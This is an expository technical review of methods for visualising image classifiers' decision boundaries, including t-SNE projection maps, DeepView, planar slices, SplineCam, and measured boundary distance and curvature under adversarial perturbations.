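No theorem describes what the decision boundary of a particular trained network looks like, so researchers often try to draw it. The most common drawing is a projection map, which reduces many-dimensional data to a plane and colours the plane by class. Rodriguez and colleagues used the usual method. They recorded a late layer's outputs for every image, reduced them to two dimensions with t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding), and coloured the plane with a k-nearest-neighbour classifier, in which the k nearest points vote on each location's colour. The late layer may output anywhere from two to a few thousand numbers per image. Once these are recorded, the network isn't used again, except that its predictions sometimes serve as the points' labels.

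### How t-SNE places the points

t-SNE starts by turning distances into affinities, which measure how strongly one point counts as another's neighbour. If xᵢ is the list of late-layer outputs for image i, the affinity of image j to image i is

P(j|i) = exp(−‖xⱼ − xᵢ‖² / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−‖xₖ − xᵢ‖² / 2σᵢ²),

where the sum runs over every image k except i. The affinities to each image add up to one, and the width σᵢ determines how fast they fall with distance. The user sets this width indirectly, through a number called the perplexity. For a perplexity of ρ, t-SNE chooses each σᵢ so that the entropy of the affinities to image i is log₂ ρ. An image that shared its affinity equally among 30 others would have an entropy of log₂ 30, so a perplexity of 30 gives each image roughly 30 neighbours.

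Next, t-SNE combines the two affinities between each pair of images into one number, Pᵢⱼ. It gives the pair a second affinity in the plane, Qᵢⱼ, which is proportional to 1/(1 + ‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖²), where yᵢ and yⱼ are the plotted points. Finally it moves the points to reduce

Σ Pᵢⱼ · log(Pᵢⱼ / Qᵢⱼ).

This sum is large when close neighbours end up far apart. A pair with almost no affinity adds almost nothing to the sum, wherever the two points lie. Such a pair influences the layout only because the Q values must add up to one. t-SNE therefore tends to keep neighbours together, but it is not designed to reproduce the distances between points that are not neighbours.

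t-SNE also loses density, because it gives every point its own σᵢ. If the points in one group are 1 unit apart and those in another are 10 units apart, a σ ten times larger in the second group gives both the same affinities, so t-SNE tends to draw them about equally wide. Rodriguez and colleagues remark that ResNet-50's points crowd along the border, but this is partly a judgement of density, which t-SNE does not preserve.

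The gaps between groups are no more reliable. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) uses the fact that adding a constant C to every squared distance leaves the affinities unchanged, because it multiplies the top and bottom of the formula for P(j|i) by the same factor, exp(−C/2σᵢ²), which cancels. Suppose there are two groups, and each point is at distance 1 from members of its own group and 10 from members of the other, so the squared distances are 1 and 100. Adding 9,900 to both gives 9,901 and 10,000, so the distances become about 99.5 and 100. The groups are now barely separate, yet t-SNE has the same set of possible plots for both data sets.

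Constructing datasets that differ in separation but give identical plots can require almost as many dimensions as there are points, which is more than many late layers have. But Bergam and colleagues also found similar plots for data with very different separation after reducing the number of dimensions.

They also found the reverse problem, where nearly identical data give very different plots. In one test, adding a single point at the centre of 400 points in two groups made the groups disappear from the plot. Adding attacked images to a plot can likewise change where t-SNE puts all the other images. t-SNE finds coordinates only for the points in a given run and has no rule for placing a new one. Liu, Ma and Zhong (2024), in *Assessing and improving reliability of neighbor embedding methods*, trace the misuse of such plots to the lack of such a rule and propose one that covers the whole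 input space.

### How often researchers misread these plots

Jeon, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics*, reviewed 136 papers that used projections to analyse data. Of these, 75 used t-SNE and 31 used UMAP, a newer method that also preserves neighbours. They concluded from earlier tests that both methods are suitable for finding clusters, outliers and a point's neighbours, but not for judging the distances between points or clusters, the density of a cluster, or how far apart two classes are.

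Researchers who use a projection to explain a classifier often judge from it how far apart the classes are. t-SNE can show how much two classes mix, but it exaggerates the distance between them. Jeon and colleagues found that the papers they reviewed often used t-SNE and UMAP for unsuitable tasks, even after well-known guides to their proper use had appeared. About 44% of the papers gave no reason for using their projection method, and almost none reported settings or random seeds.

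### The border between the colours

With k = 1, the coloured border runs halfway between neighbouring points with different labels. If two such points are 2 units apart, the border passes 1 unit from each, whether the network classified the images with 51% confidence or 99.99%. So a point's distance from the border depends on where t-SNE put the points with other labels.

The choice of k also changes the shape of the border, even when the network stays the same. With k = 1, a single "pneumonia" point among many "normal" ones gets its own island of colour. With k = 5, the island disappears because most of the nearest points are "normal".

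The network's own boundary has a simple form in the space of late-layer outputs. The last layer computes each logit as zᵢ = wᵢ·t + bᵢ, where t is the list of features that enters it. As *Decision Explanation and Feature Importance for Invertible Networks* (2019) notes, setting two logits equal gives

wᵢ·t + bᵢ = wⱼ·t + bⱼ,

which describes a flat plane. If the recorded outputs are the two logits themselves, the boundary is the straight line z₁ = z₂, for a five-layer network and a fifty-layer one alike. With more classes, flat pieces enclose each class in a single convex region, so there can be no islands.

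Any bends and islands in a map of these outputs therefore come from t-SNE and the nearest-neighbour classifier. The true boundary may be very complicated in the space of images, because the earlier layers bend that space before the last layer divides it. It can also be curved in the outputs of an earlier layer, if non-linear layers follow.

*The Vanishing Decision Boundary Complexity and the Strong First Component* (Yao, 2022) mapped the boundary between CIFAR-10 cats and dogs using their last-layer features from VGG19, a network without skip connections. Yao reduced the 512 features to two with principal component analysis (PCA), which projects data onto the directions in which they vary most. To colour each location on the map, Yao averaged the original features of the nearest training images and applied the network's last layer to the average. The boundary was nearly straight for the fully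 trained network. It had complicated shapes slightly earlier in training, when the network already classified more than 99% of the training images correctly.

Yao interprets the complicated shapes in these maps as complexity that appears in the decision boundary and then vanishes. But the last layer is linear throughout training, so the boundary in the 512-dimensional feature space was flat at every stage. The shapes must have come from the reduction to two dimensions and the averaging, in places where cats and dogs overlapped. Training changed how well the features separated the two classes, and by the end the first principal component alone was enough to classify every training image correctly.

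### Multiplying the logits by ten

Even an undistorted plot of the logits would not show how far an image is from the boundary in the space of images. For example, the two-pixel classifier F(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5 can be treated as a network with logits z₁ = F and z₂ = 0. The image (3, 2) has logits (12, 0), which lie 12/√2, or about 8.5, from the line z₁ = z₂. Multiplying the last layer's weights and constants by ten moves the logits to (120, 0), about 85 from the line, so the network would appear ten times safer in the plot. But every prediction stays the same, and the image is still 2.4 from the boundary in the space of images.

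t-SNE happens to remove this difference, because each σᵢ grows tenfold along with the distances and the affinities stay the same. But it cannot restore information that the outputs never contained. Consider two one-pixel networks and two images, at x = 0 and x = 1:

- Network A: F(x) = 1 − 2x
- Network B: F(x) = 1 − 20·max(0, x) + 20·max(0, x − 0.1)

Networks A and B both give the first image a score of 1 and the second a score of −1, so any map made from these scores is the same for both networks. But the first image is 0.5 from network A's boundary and only 0.05 from network B's.

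Plotting attacked images as well would show the difference. With a budget of 0.1, an attack lowers the first image's score to 0.8 in network A and to −1 in network B. The useful information would then come from the attack, and a table of robust accuracies would present it more precisely.

### Maps that query the network

A better kind of map colours each location in the plane by the classifier's own prediction. In *Constructing and Visualizing High-Quality Classifier Decision Boundary Maps*, Rodrigues, Espadoto and colleagues (2019) project the images instead of the network's features. They then train a second network as an inverse projection, which turns any location in the plane into an image for the classifier to label. (Rodrigues and colleagues are a different group from Rodriguez and colleagues, who made the X-ray plots.)

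To find out which projections work best, Rodrigues and colleagues made 112 maps by combining 28 projections with four classifiers. The classifiers had to tell T-shirts from ankle boots in small greyscale pictures, chosen so that a flat boundary could separate the classes. All four were at least 99.9% accurate. A good map would show two solid regions with a smooth, nearly straight border, but several projections gave jagged borders or scattered regions. One classifier was logistic regression, whose boundary is always flat, so the projection must have caused any badly broken-up map of it. The researchers picked out five projections by eye, including t-SNE and UMAP.

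They then used these five projections on a harder task with ten classes of clothing. For a given projection, the maps of all four classifiers looked quite similar. Logistic regression's map had only slightly simpler borders than the others, although the convolutional network could have had a far more complicated boundary. The choice of projection clearly changed how compact the regions were and how simple their borders looked. The complexity of a border in such a map is therefore poor evidence of how complex the classifier's boundary is.

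Filtering the points also changes the borders. Rodrigues and colleagues compared each point's nearest neighbours in the plane with its nearest neighbours among the original images, and removed the points for which the two sets overlapped least. Removing 15% to 20% of the points gave smoother borders and fewer islands. This probably removes real errors, but it also lets an analyst smooth a border by removing more points.

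The same study tested whether distance to the border in the map can replace distance to the real boundary. Images near a border in the map were generally closer to the real boundary than those deep inside a region. But locations equally far from a border in the map could be at quite different distances from the real boundary, even for a linear classifier on artificial data. Rodrigues and colleagues concluded that distance in the map cannot replace distance to the real boundary.

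Their results for a network that classifies clothing show how misleading the map can be about adversarial attacks. When they used adversarial perturbations to estimate each point's distance to the boundary, nearly the whole map was very close to it, even places deep inside a coloured region. They found that an attack could easily change the label of almost every image.

Later methods are faster and less noisy. *SDBM*, by Oliveira, Espadoto and colleagues, describes the earlier maps as slow, noisy and sensitive to settings, and uses a supervised projection to get clearer regions. *ShapDBM* (2026) builds its maps from Shapley values, which estimate how much each input value contributes to a prediction.

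*Fundamental Limitations of Inverse Projections and Decision Maps* (Wang and Telea, 2024) found that inverse projections always produce a surface-like set of inputs, however many dimensions the data have. For 224 × 224 greyscale images, a map made with one covers only a two-dimensional sheet in a space of 50,176 dimensions, and the boundary point nearest to an image will usually lie off that sheet. Different inverse projections also produce different sheets, and *Investigating desirable properties of inverse projections* reports that they lead to significantly different maps of the same classifier.

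### DeepView

Another way to improve the map is to let the network's outputs guide the projection. Schulz, Hinder and Hammer (2019), in *DeepView*, measure the distance between two images by walking along the straight line from one to the other in small steps. Each step adds

(1 − λ) · (change in the output probabilities) + λ · (change in the image),

where the setting λ fixes the balance between the two terms. They used λ = 0.65. Two similar images are therefore far apart if the network's prediction changes between them. UMAP turns these distances into a plot, and an inverse projection then supplies an image for each location, which the network classifies.

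Schulz and colleagues tested DeepView on a ResNet-20 and 300 CIFAR-10 images. A point's five nearest neighbours in the plot correctly predicted the network's label for it 96.3% of the time with DeepView, compared with 18.3% with ordinary UMAP on the pixels. Guessing among the ten classes would be right about 10% of the time. Much of DeepView's gain comes from its design, because it uses the network's outputs to decide which points belong together.

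The second check compared the label the network gave each original image with the label it gave the image that the inverse projection produced at the same location. The labels matched for 99.5% of the images used to fit the inverse projection but only 83.3% of the others, where the map's colour was therefore wrong about one time in six. On a set of clothing pictures, the figures were 98.6% and 95.0%. These checks test only labels, so even a perfect score would not show that the map's distances were correct.

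Unlike t-SNE, DeepView is also sensitive to the scale of the logits. If one of two classes has a logit 0.5 higher than the other, its probability is 0.62. Multiplying the logits by ten raises the difference to 5 and the probability to 0.993. This doesn't move the boundary, but it changes DeepView's distances and may change the map. Two networks with the same boundaries can therefore have different DeepView maps simply because one is more confident.

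Rodrigues and colleagues object to using labels to guide a projection, because the plot no longer shows the actual data space. The approach also has practical drawbacks. Wang, Machado and Telea (2023) compared three kinds of decision map on five data sets in *Quantitative and Qualitative Comparison of Decision-Map Techniques for Explaining Classification Models*. They advise against DeepView when the data set is large and speed matters, or when the user needs a smooth map.

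### What the maps are good for

Projection maps can still help researchers find things to investigate. Bergam and colleagues cite proofs that t-SNE shows well-separated, round clusters in the data as clusters in the plot. However, a plot can also show clusters when the data has no strong ones. Rodrigues and colleagues found that a classifier's mistakes gathered near the borders and on small islands in their maps, which suggests where to collect more training images.

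DeepView helped to uncover two problems. Schulz and colleagues added an adversarial image of a ship to their CIFAR-10 plot, and it appeared in a small pocket of "car" inside the "ship" region. The network's label changed from ship to car and back across a series of similar-looking images generated in and around the pocket, although the images inside it still looked like ships. In another test, they tampered with a clothing classifier's training images so that a small pattern in the corner of a picture would change the classifier's label. The classifier was still 90% accurate on clean images, so measuring its accuracy would hardly have revealed the problem. On the map, some bags lay suspiciously close to the trousers, and a closer look at that area revealed the pattern.

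The evidence on outliers is mixed. Jeon and colleagues cite a user study in which t-SNE and UMAP were the best methods for spotting outliers. But when Bergam and colleagues plotted 5,050 bank customers, 50 of them fraudulent, t-SNE mixed the fraudulent customers with the rest, while PCA kept most of them apart. They also proved that however extreme a point is in the original data, t-SNE cannot place it much farther from the other points than about three times the width of the area those points cover. Outliers that appear in a t-SNE plot are worth investigating, but their absence is not evidence that the data contain none.

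### Comparing two networks

Anyone who uses maps to argue that a larger network has a more complex boundary is testing a hypothesis, which calls for more care than exploring data. *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) reports that researchers in biology, chemistry, physics and business often use projections to confirm ideas as well as to explore data, in ways that may lead to bias.

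A fair comparison needs the same images, perplexity, k and attack budget for both networks. It is better still to project the images once and colour the same grid of generated images by each network's predictions, because any difference in colour must then come from the networks. Projecting each network's features separately gives two different planes, which can also leave out different amounts of information. Yao found that the first principal component accounts for much more of the variation in VGG19's features than in ResNet-18's, so a flat plot omits more of the variation in ResNet-18's features.

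Both training and projection are partly random, so a comparison needs several trained copies of each network and several t-SNE runs for each copy. *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles* (2026) reports that clusters and outliers change from run to run on some data sets, while on others the plots are extremely stable even when they fit noise. A difference between two networks should therefore not count as evidence if it disappears with a new seed, and it may be an artefact even if it persists.

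To help catch such artefacts, researchers can also put a linear classifier through the same procedure and see how much its border bends, since any curvature is an error. They can judge the plots without knowing which network produced each one, too.

The most important control is to compare the plot with each image's distance to the decision boundary in image space, which an attack such as DeepFool can estimate. If images close to the border in the plot do not also have small estimated distances, the plot cannot explain why one network is more vulnerable than another. Even if they do, the estimated distances are better evidence than the plot.

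## Slices through the space of images

A slice is a flat plane cut through the space of images. Each point on it is a real input, coloured by the class the network predicts for it, and distances on the plane are true distances in that space. A slice therefore avoids the main fault of a projection map, where the algorithm that flattens the data can change the shape of the boundary. However, a slice leaves out almost every direction in which an attacker could change an image.

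### Making a slice

Three images x₁, x₂ and x₃ determine a plane. The first direction runs from x₁ towards x₂, scaled to length one:

u₁ = (x₂ − x₁) / ‖x₂ − x₁‖.

The second comes from x₃ − x₁, once the part of it that lies along u₁ has been subtracted:

w = (x₃ − x₁) − [(x₃ − x₁)·u₁] u₁, and u₂ = w / ‖w‖.

The two directions are perpendicular, and the point with coordinates (a, b) on the plane is the image

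s(a, b) = x₁ + a·u₁ + b·u₂.

To draw the slice, a program computes this image for each point on a grid, runs the network on it and colours the point by the predicted class.

For example, take three-pixel images with brightness from 0 to 10: x₁ = (0, 0, 0), x₂ = (3, 4, 0) and x₃ = (5, 0, 3). Then u₁ = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and u₂ = (0.64, −0.48, 0.6), which puts x₂ at (5, 0) on the plane and x₃ at (3, 5). The grid point (2.5, 2.5) is the image (3.1, 0.8, 1.5), a blend of 30% of the first image, 20% of the second and 50% of the third. Every point inside the triangle is a blend of the three images. A slice through photographs of an airplane, a frog and a bird therefore consists mostly of unrealistic mixtures, and only points near the three originals resemble real photographs.

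### Photographs, noise and adversarial directions

The choice of points strongly affects what a slice looks like. In *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?*, Somepalli, Fowl and colleagues (2022) found several class regions in planes through CIFAR-10 photographs. Slices through images of random pixels were nearly uniform, and one network, DenseNet-121, labelled all such images "bird". They also proved that a network whose output changes slowly enough gives almost the same output for nearly all images of random pixels. A slice through noise can therefore make a network's boundary look simple even if the network is very easy to attack.

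A third kind of slice, the church window plot, includes an adversarial direction. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) shows planes through a clean image, a misclassified copy with random noise, and a misclassified copy found by PGD. For one CIFAR-10 image, with pixel values from 0 to 1, the noisy copies were typically a Euclidean distance of 2.22 from the original, while the PGD copy was only 0.159 away. Both errors lay in the same region of the slice, across a nearly straight border from the clean image.

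A flat boundary can be very close even if random noise rarely crosses it. Only the part of the noise perpendicular to the boundary matters, and it has the same standard deviation σ as the noise in a single pixel. If 1% of noisy copies cross the boundary, the boundary must be 2.33σ away. With σ = 0.1, this distance is 0.23, while a typical noisy CIFAR-10 image is 5.54 from the original. Ford and colleagues found that this formula predicted the distances to errors found by PGD well for most test images.

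Comparing church window plots requires checking their scales. *DeepAdversaries* (2021), a study of galaxy classifiers, scales each axis separately for each image to run from −1 to 1, which makes plots of different images hard to compare. The same scaling could make two networks look equally robust even if one network's decision boundary is ten times closer to the image than the other's.

### Comparing designs

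Somepalli and colleagues used slices through photographs to test whether two networks trained on CIFAR-10 learn the same boundary. They compared a fully connected network, DenseNet-121, ResNet-18, VGG-19, three very wide WideResNets, a vision transformer (which processes an image as a sequence of patches) and an MLP-Mixer (which processes patches with fully connected layers).

Their reproducibility score is the share of points in a slice that two networks label the same way. For each pair of networks, they averaged the score over 500 random triplets of training images, with 2,500 points per slice. Two ResNet-18s trained from different random starting weights agreed on 83.74% of the points. The score was 80.92% for VGG-19, 75.13% for the vision transformer and 66.51% for MLP-Mixer. The widest WideResNet scored 86.61%, the highest of the networks trained in the ordinary way.

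Slices can show differences between networks that are hard to see from test images alone. According to the supplement to *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?*, pairs of ResNet-18s agreed on 95.96% of unaltered test images, 12 percentage points more than on the slices. ResNet-18's reproducibility also ranged from 79.81% to 87.22% depending on the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the weights, so a comparison of network sizes should keep the optimiser fixed.

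The convolutional networks had similar boundaries with and without skip connections. The fully connected network's regions were considerably more broken up. Skip connections may have made the X-ray ResNets more vulnerable, but they had no visible effect on the boundary in these slices. However, a plane through photographs could easily miss a change that matters only in adversarial directions.

### Fragmentation and width

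In the experiment most relevant to network size, Somepalli and colleagues varied the width of ResNet-18 from k = 1 to k = 64 while keeping its depth the same. The value of k sets the number of filters in each layer, and the standard network has k = 64. They trained one set of networks on correct CIFAR-10 labels and another with 20% of the labels replaced by random wrong ones, all for 4,000 passes through the data.

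They measured boundary complexity by fragmentation, the number of separate class regions in a slice, averaged over 1,000 triplets. In networks trained with wrong labels, fragmentation rose to a sharp peak near k = 10 and then fell. The regions were smooth at k = 4, chaotic at k = 10, and becoming smooth again by k = 20. Networks trained on correct labels had a smaller peak near k = 7.

The peak comes at about the width where the network can just fit its training data. Error on test images followed a similar course when some labels were wrong, falling until k = 4, rising until k = 10 and then falling again, a pattern known as double descent. At k = 10, however, the network trained with some wrong labels fitted most of the correctly labelled images but not all of the wrongly labelled ones.

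Somepalli and colleagues conclude that most of the fragments come from instability in training and aren't needed to give wrongly labelled images their wrong labels. Much wider networks fit almost all the wrong labels with fewer fragments, and pairs of networks trained from different starting weights agreed least near the peak.

These results contradict the rule that larger networks have more complex boundaries. Widening the network made the boundary more complex only up to about k = 10, and the standard ResNet-18 is more than six times that wide. This suggests that extra width makes the boundary smoother in networks of practical width, at least on planes through training images. The experiments did not vary depth, which differed among Rodriguez and colleagues' ResNets.

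Somepalli and colleagues also measured how far an image can move in a random direction before its label changes. This distance rose with width from k = 10 onwards, even for wrongly labelled images. The result agrees with von Berg and colleagues' finding that boundary distance rises with width, but an attacker chooses the direction rather than moving at random.

Gamba, Englesson and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation*, found a similar peak by a different method. They measured the gradient of the loss at the training images for convolutional networks of increasing width. On CIFAR-10 with 20% wrong labels, the gradient was steepest near the smallest width at which the network could fit the data, and it fell rapidly in wider networks. This fall doesn't show that the boundary moved away from the images, because greater confidence also shrinks the gradient of the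 loss. Gamba and colleagues also note that the random changes they used to explore the area around each image are unlikely to hit adversarial directions.

### Using fragmentation to predict test performance

In *Is network fragmentation a useful complexity measure?*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2024) confirmed the peak with a different design. Their networks had four convolutional layers with k, 2k, 4k and 8k channels, for k between 4 and 64, and they gave 10% of the CIFAR-10 training images wrong labels. They counted each network's regions in the same 500 slices, each of which passed through three training images of one class. Fragmentation again peaked where the networks were just large enough to fit their training data, and the peak was higher with wrong labels.

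They also took slices through the networks' internal feature spaces. Fragmentation fell with each successive convolutional layer, so a slice through a late layer can look much simpler than one through the images.

Mouton and colleagues then tested whether fragmentation predicts the generalisation gap, the difference between a network's performance on training and test images. They used a public benchmark of trained image classifiers, divided into eight tasks. Within each task, they ranked the networks by predicted gap, using only the training data. Besides counting regions, they measured foreign-class area, the share of a slice that the network assigns to classes other than those of the three images. The table gives the rank correlation with the true gap, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no better than chance.

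| Task | Number of regions | Foreign-class area |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.23 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| 4 | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| 6 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| 7 | 0.30 | 0.52 |
| 8 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| 9 | 0.50 | 0.75 |

The benchmark reserves tasks 6 to 9 for the final test. On these tasks, the average correlation was 0.54 for the number of regions and 0.66 for foreign-class area. A correlation of 0.54 means that about 77% of pairs of networks were in the right order. On the benchmark's official score, foreign-class area reached 25.94 and the number of regions reached 17.01. An earlier measure based on distances to the decision boundary scored slightly higher, at 27.26.

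These are good results for predicting accuracy on clean images. Neither Somepalli and colleagues nor Mouton and colleagues measured robust accuracy at any width, so their experiments cannot show whether a network with fewer fragments resists attack better. *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (2020) found that robust error kept falling up to the widest network tested, but it used adversarial training and did not measure fragmentation.

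### Computing the boundary exactly

A grid can miss any region that fits between its points. *SplineCam* (Humayun, Balestriero and colleagues, 2023) avoids this problem by computing the boundary in a slice exactly, up to numerical precision. The method works for piecewise-linear networks, such as those with ReLU units.

Each unit in the first layer switches on or off along a straight line in the slice, and these lines cut the slice into polygons. Within one polygon, the first layer is a fixed linear function, so the units of the second layer also switch along straight lines there. SplineCam cuts each polygon along those lines and repeats the process for every layer. In each final polygon, the difference F between two logits is linear, so the decision boundary either crosses the polygon as a straight segment or does not appear in it.

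The small network F(x) = 1 − max(0, x₁) − max(0, x₂) needs only one round. Its units switch at x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 0, which cuts the plane into four quarters. Where both inputs are negative, F is 1 and there is no boundary. F equals 1 − x₁ where only x₁ is positive, 1 − x₂ where only x₂ is positive, and 1 − x₁ − x₂ where both are positive. Setting each of these to zero gives the three pieces of the boundary.

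Large networks produce far more polygons. Three slices for a convolutional classifier of cat photographs contained between 60,455 and 119,895 polygons each and took 5 to 14 minutes each to compute. Computing 1,000 polygons for VGG16, which has 138 million weights, took about seven minutes.

The number of polygons is a poor measure of the decision boundary's complexity. Humayun and colleagues found that the number rose with width in both fully connected and convolutional networks, whereas fragmentation falls with width once a network can fit its data. Most lines in a SplineCam picture mark where a unit switches, and the predicted label is usually the same on both sides. The number of polygons also depends on the architecture. In the same slice through MNIST digits, a convolutional network with 39,780 weights had 8,814 polygons and a fully connected one with 44,860 weights had 318.

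Researchers still use SplineCam, for instance in *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026), but it would be awkward to apply to the X-ray networks. Although the theory covers max pooling, Humayun and colleagues replaced it with other operations in their VGG experiments, and *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025) lists SplineCam's lack of support for max pooling as a limitation. Replacing the max pooling in the five-layer CBR-LargeT would change the network whose robustness needs explaining.

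### Pieces that join up outside the slice

Even an exact slice can make a class look more broken up than it is. A straight cut through a bent pipe can produce two separate rings, although the pipe is in one piece. Similarly, two separate areas labeled "ship" in a slice may belong to one region that connects outside the plane.

There is good evidence that this is common. *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks* (2019) examined the straight lines between all pairs of correctly classified ships in a test set. The network's label stayed "ship" along 89% of them, and every pair could be joined by a path that stayed within the class, though some paths needed several straight lines. Swaminathan and Akgün (2026), in *Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers*, also looked for holes. For six ImageNet classifiers, they built 6,000 closed loops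 inside class regions and tried to span each one with a surface of images that all had the same label. They succeeded every time, and checked the surfaces at a resolution of about half a grey level per pixel.

Fragmentation therefore measures how much a boundary winds in and out of a plane, and it probably overstates the number of separate regions in the full space. It also doesn't measure how close images are to the boundary. A class region can be in one piece and still have its boundary very close to every image in it.

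### How far away the boundary looks

On any slice through an image, the boundary appears at least as far away as it really is, because the shortest route to it may leave the plane. For a flat boundary and a random plane, the size of the error is easy to calculate. Let D be the true distance and n the direction of the shortest route, with length one. If only a part of n with length c lies in the plane, the boundary appears at distance D/c. The squares of n's components along d perpendicular directions add up to one, so each is 1/d on average. The plane contains two such directions, so c² averages 2/d, and the boundary appears about

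√(d/2)

times farther away than it is. The factor is about 39 for CIFAR-10 images (d = 3,072), 158 for greyscale X-rays of 224 × 224 pixels and 274 for colour images of that size. An adversarial example at distance 0.159 from a CIFAR-10 image would correspond to a boundary about 6 away in the slice, so the image would seem to be safely inside its region.

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved a general form of this result. If an attacker may use only a random set of m directions, the smallest successful perturbation is about √(d/m) times as long as the smallest one overall. They extended this to curved boundaries whose curvature is small enough. In tests on four trained networks, with m between a quarter and a hundredth of d, the average ratio was within 10% of √(d/m). The ratio varies much more in a plane, which has only two directions.

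On a random plane through an image, a flat boundary appears farther away than it is. The probability that its distance is overstated by a factor of less than r is about exp(−d/(2r²)), where d is the dimension of the image space. For CIFAR-10, the factor is between 23 and 173 on nine planes in ten, and below 10 on only about one in five million. This variation can reverse a comparison between networks. Suppose one network's boundary is twice as far from an image as another's, and the shortest routes to them point in unrelated directions. On a random plane, the nearer boundary will still appear farther away one time in five.

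Humayun and colleagues suggest that a single slice may be enough to characterise a network near an image, because the average area of the polygons varied little between random planes. One slice may be enough for polygon areas, but the calculation above shows that it is not enough for boundary distance. Averaging over many planes helps if the boundary is flat, but if the boundary bends, a slice may show a distant part of it that has little to do with the nearest part.

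The factor of 39 may be too large for the slices of Somepalli and colleagues, because a plane through three photographs is not random and contains directions that lead from one class to another. But there is no reason to expect those slices to contain the shortest route to the boundary, and their grids are coarse. If two CIFAR-10 images differ by 0.25 per pixel value, they are 13.9 apart. A 50 × 50 grid that covers them with a 10% margin then has steps of about 0.34, twice the distance at which Ford and colleagues found an adversarial example.

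A slice that includes an adversarial direction can still miss closer errors. In a church window plot for a photograph of a panda, Ford and colleagues showed an adversarial example at distance 0.189, where the network's label changed to a target class they had chosen. An attack that could choose any wrong class found an error outside the slice at distance 0.024, about eight times closer. The shape of the boundary in a slice can also mislead, since Paiton and colleagues found the boundary much more curved along adversarial directions than along random ones.

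## Measured distance and curvature of the boundary

A slice shows the decision boundary where a chosen plane cuts it, which is rarely where the boundary comes closest to an image. Paiton and colleagues therefore searched for the closest boundary points and measured the boundary there. In networks trained on CIFAR-10, the boundary was close to the images in many directions at once, and adversarial training moved it farther away and flattened it. Rodriguez and colleagues, by contrast, concluded from projection maps that adversarial training makes boundaries more complicated.

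### Searching for the boundary

The search starts with an attack. For an image x, it looks for the perturbation δ that minimises

1/L(x + δ) + c · ‖δ‖₂,

where L is the usual training loss for the correct class and ‖δ‖₂ is the Euclidean length of δ. The first term is small when the network gives the correct class a low probability, and the second is small when the perturbation is short. The number c sets the balance between them, and the program tries different values. The label has to change, and every pixel value has to stay between 0 and 1. The result, δ₁, approximates the shortest route from the image to the boundary.

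The program then searches for a second short perturbation, δ₂, perpendicular to δ₁, then a third perpendicular to both, and so on up to 50 perturbations. Each length is an upper limit on the minimum, because the search may miss a shorter perturbation.

The 50 directions define a slice with 50 dimensions instead of two, chosen to contain nearby parts of the boundary. To see what happens between these directions, Paiton and colleagues also located the boundary along 100 random directions within each slice.

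The experiment used 100 test images, ten from each class, all of which the networks classified correctly. It compared a ResNet-50 with a much larger WideResNet, which has 70 layers and 16 times the basic number of filters per layer. One copy of each network had standard training and another had adversarial training with a perturbation size of 0.5.

### How close the boundary is

The table shows how many of the 100 images ResNet-50 still classified correctly after a perturbation of the given Euclidean length. (Paiton and colleagues report these results multiplied by each network's clean accuracy, and the table undoes that.)

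| Length | Standard training: 1st direction | Standard training: 10th direction | Adversarial training: 1st direction | Adversarial training: 10th direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 54 | 88 | 95 | 100 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 11 | 88 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 72 | 96 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 81 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 19 |

After standard training, a perturbation of length 0.25 in the first direction changed the label of 98 images, and one in the tenth direction changed the label of 89. Spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, a perturbation of that length changes each value by little more than 1 on a scale of 0 to 255. Adversarial training raised the median distance to the boundary in the first direction from between 0.1 and 0.25 to between 0.5 and 1. However, the training perturbations had length 0.5, and 28 images were still within that distance of the boundary. *Not So Robust After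 All* (2023) similarly reports that a network trained with a limit on the largest pixel change had an average distance to the boundary smaller than that limit.

The boundary must bend to be this close in so many perpendicular directions. If it had one flat piece between the image's class and each of the nine others, an exact search could find at most nine perpendicular directions that reach the boundary, because any further direction would run parallel to all nine pieces. The actual search was approximate, but it found 50 directions for every image.

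The boundary was usually about as close between those directions as along them. Paiton and colleagues take this as evidence that adversarial examples fill large, continuous areas rather than isolated points. However, they left out boundary points outside the allowed pixel range, which excluded up to 60% of the sampled directions after standard training and up to 40% after adversarial training. Longer perturbations are more likely to leave the range, so the remaining sample probably makes the boundary look closer than it is.

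The pattern is also much weaker on MNIST, although Paiton and colleagues describe the results as largely consistent. On CIFAR-10, perturbations of length 0.25 reduced ResNet-50's accuracy to 1.9% in the first direction and 7.6% in the fifth. On MNIST, perturbations of length 2 reduced the accuracy of a network with standard training to 1.8% in the first direction but only to 83.5% in the fifth, so a digit's boundary is close in only a few directions.

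After standard training, the boundary was about as far from the images in the WideResNet as in ResNet-50. This counts against the claim that larger networks have closer boundaries, but Paiton and colleagues trained only one CIFAR-10 network of each kind. Both networks are also large and belong to the same family, so the result may not extend to a five-layer network. After adversarial training, the boundary was farther away in the WideResNet, but this difference was small compared with the effect of adversarial training, and the two networks' training settings also differed.

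*Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* (Mickisch, Assion and colleagues, 2020) gives another reason to look at training before size. On MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10, the boundary moved closer to the images as standard training went on, even after training and test errors were low. Size alone cannot explain this, because a network's size does not change during training. Adversarial training appeared to prevent the movement.

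### Curvature, starting with a circle

The curvature of a circle is one divided by its radius. A circle of radius 2 has curvature 0.5, while one of radius 100 has curvature 0.01 and looks almost straight over a short distance. A straight line has curvature zero.

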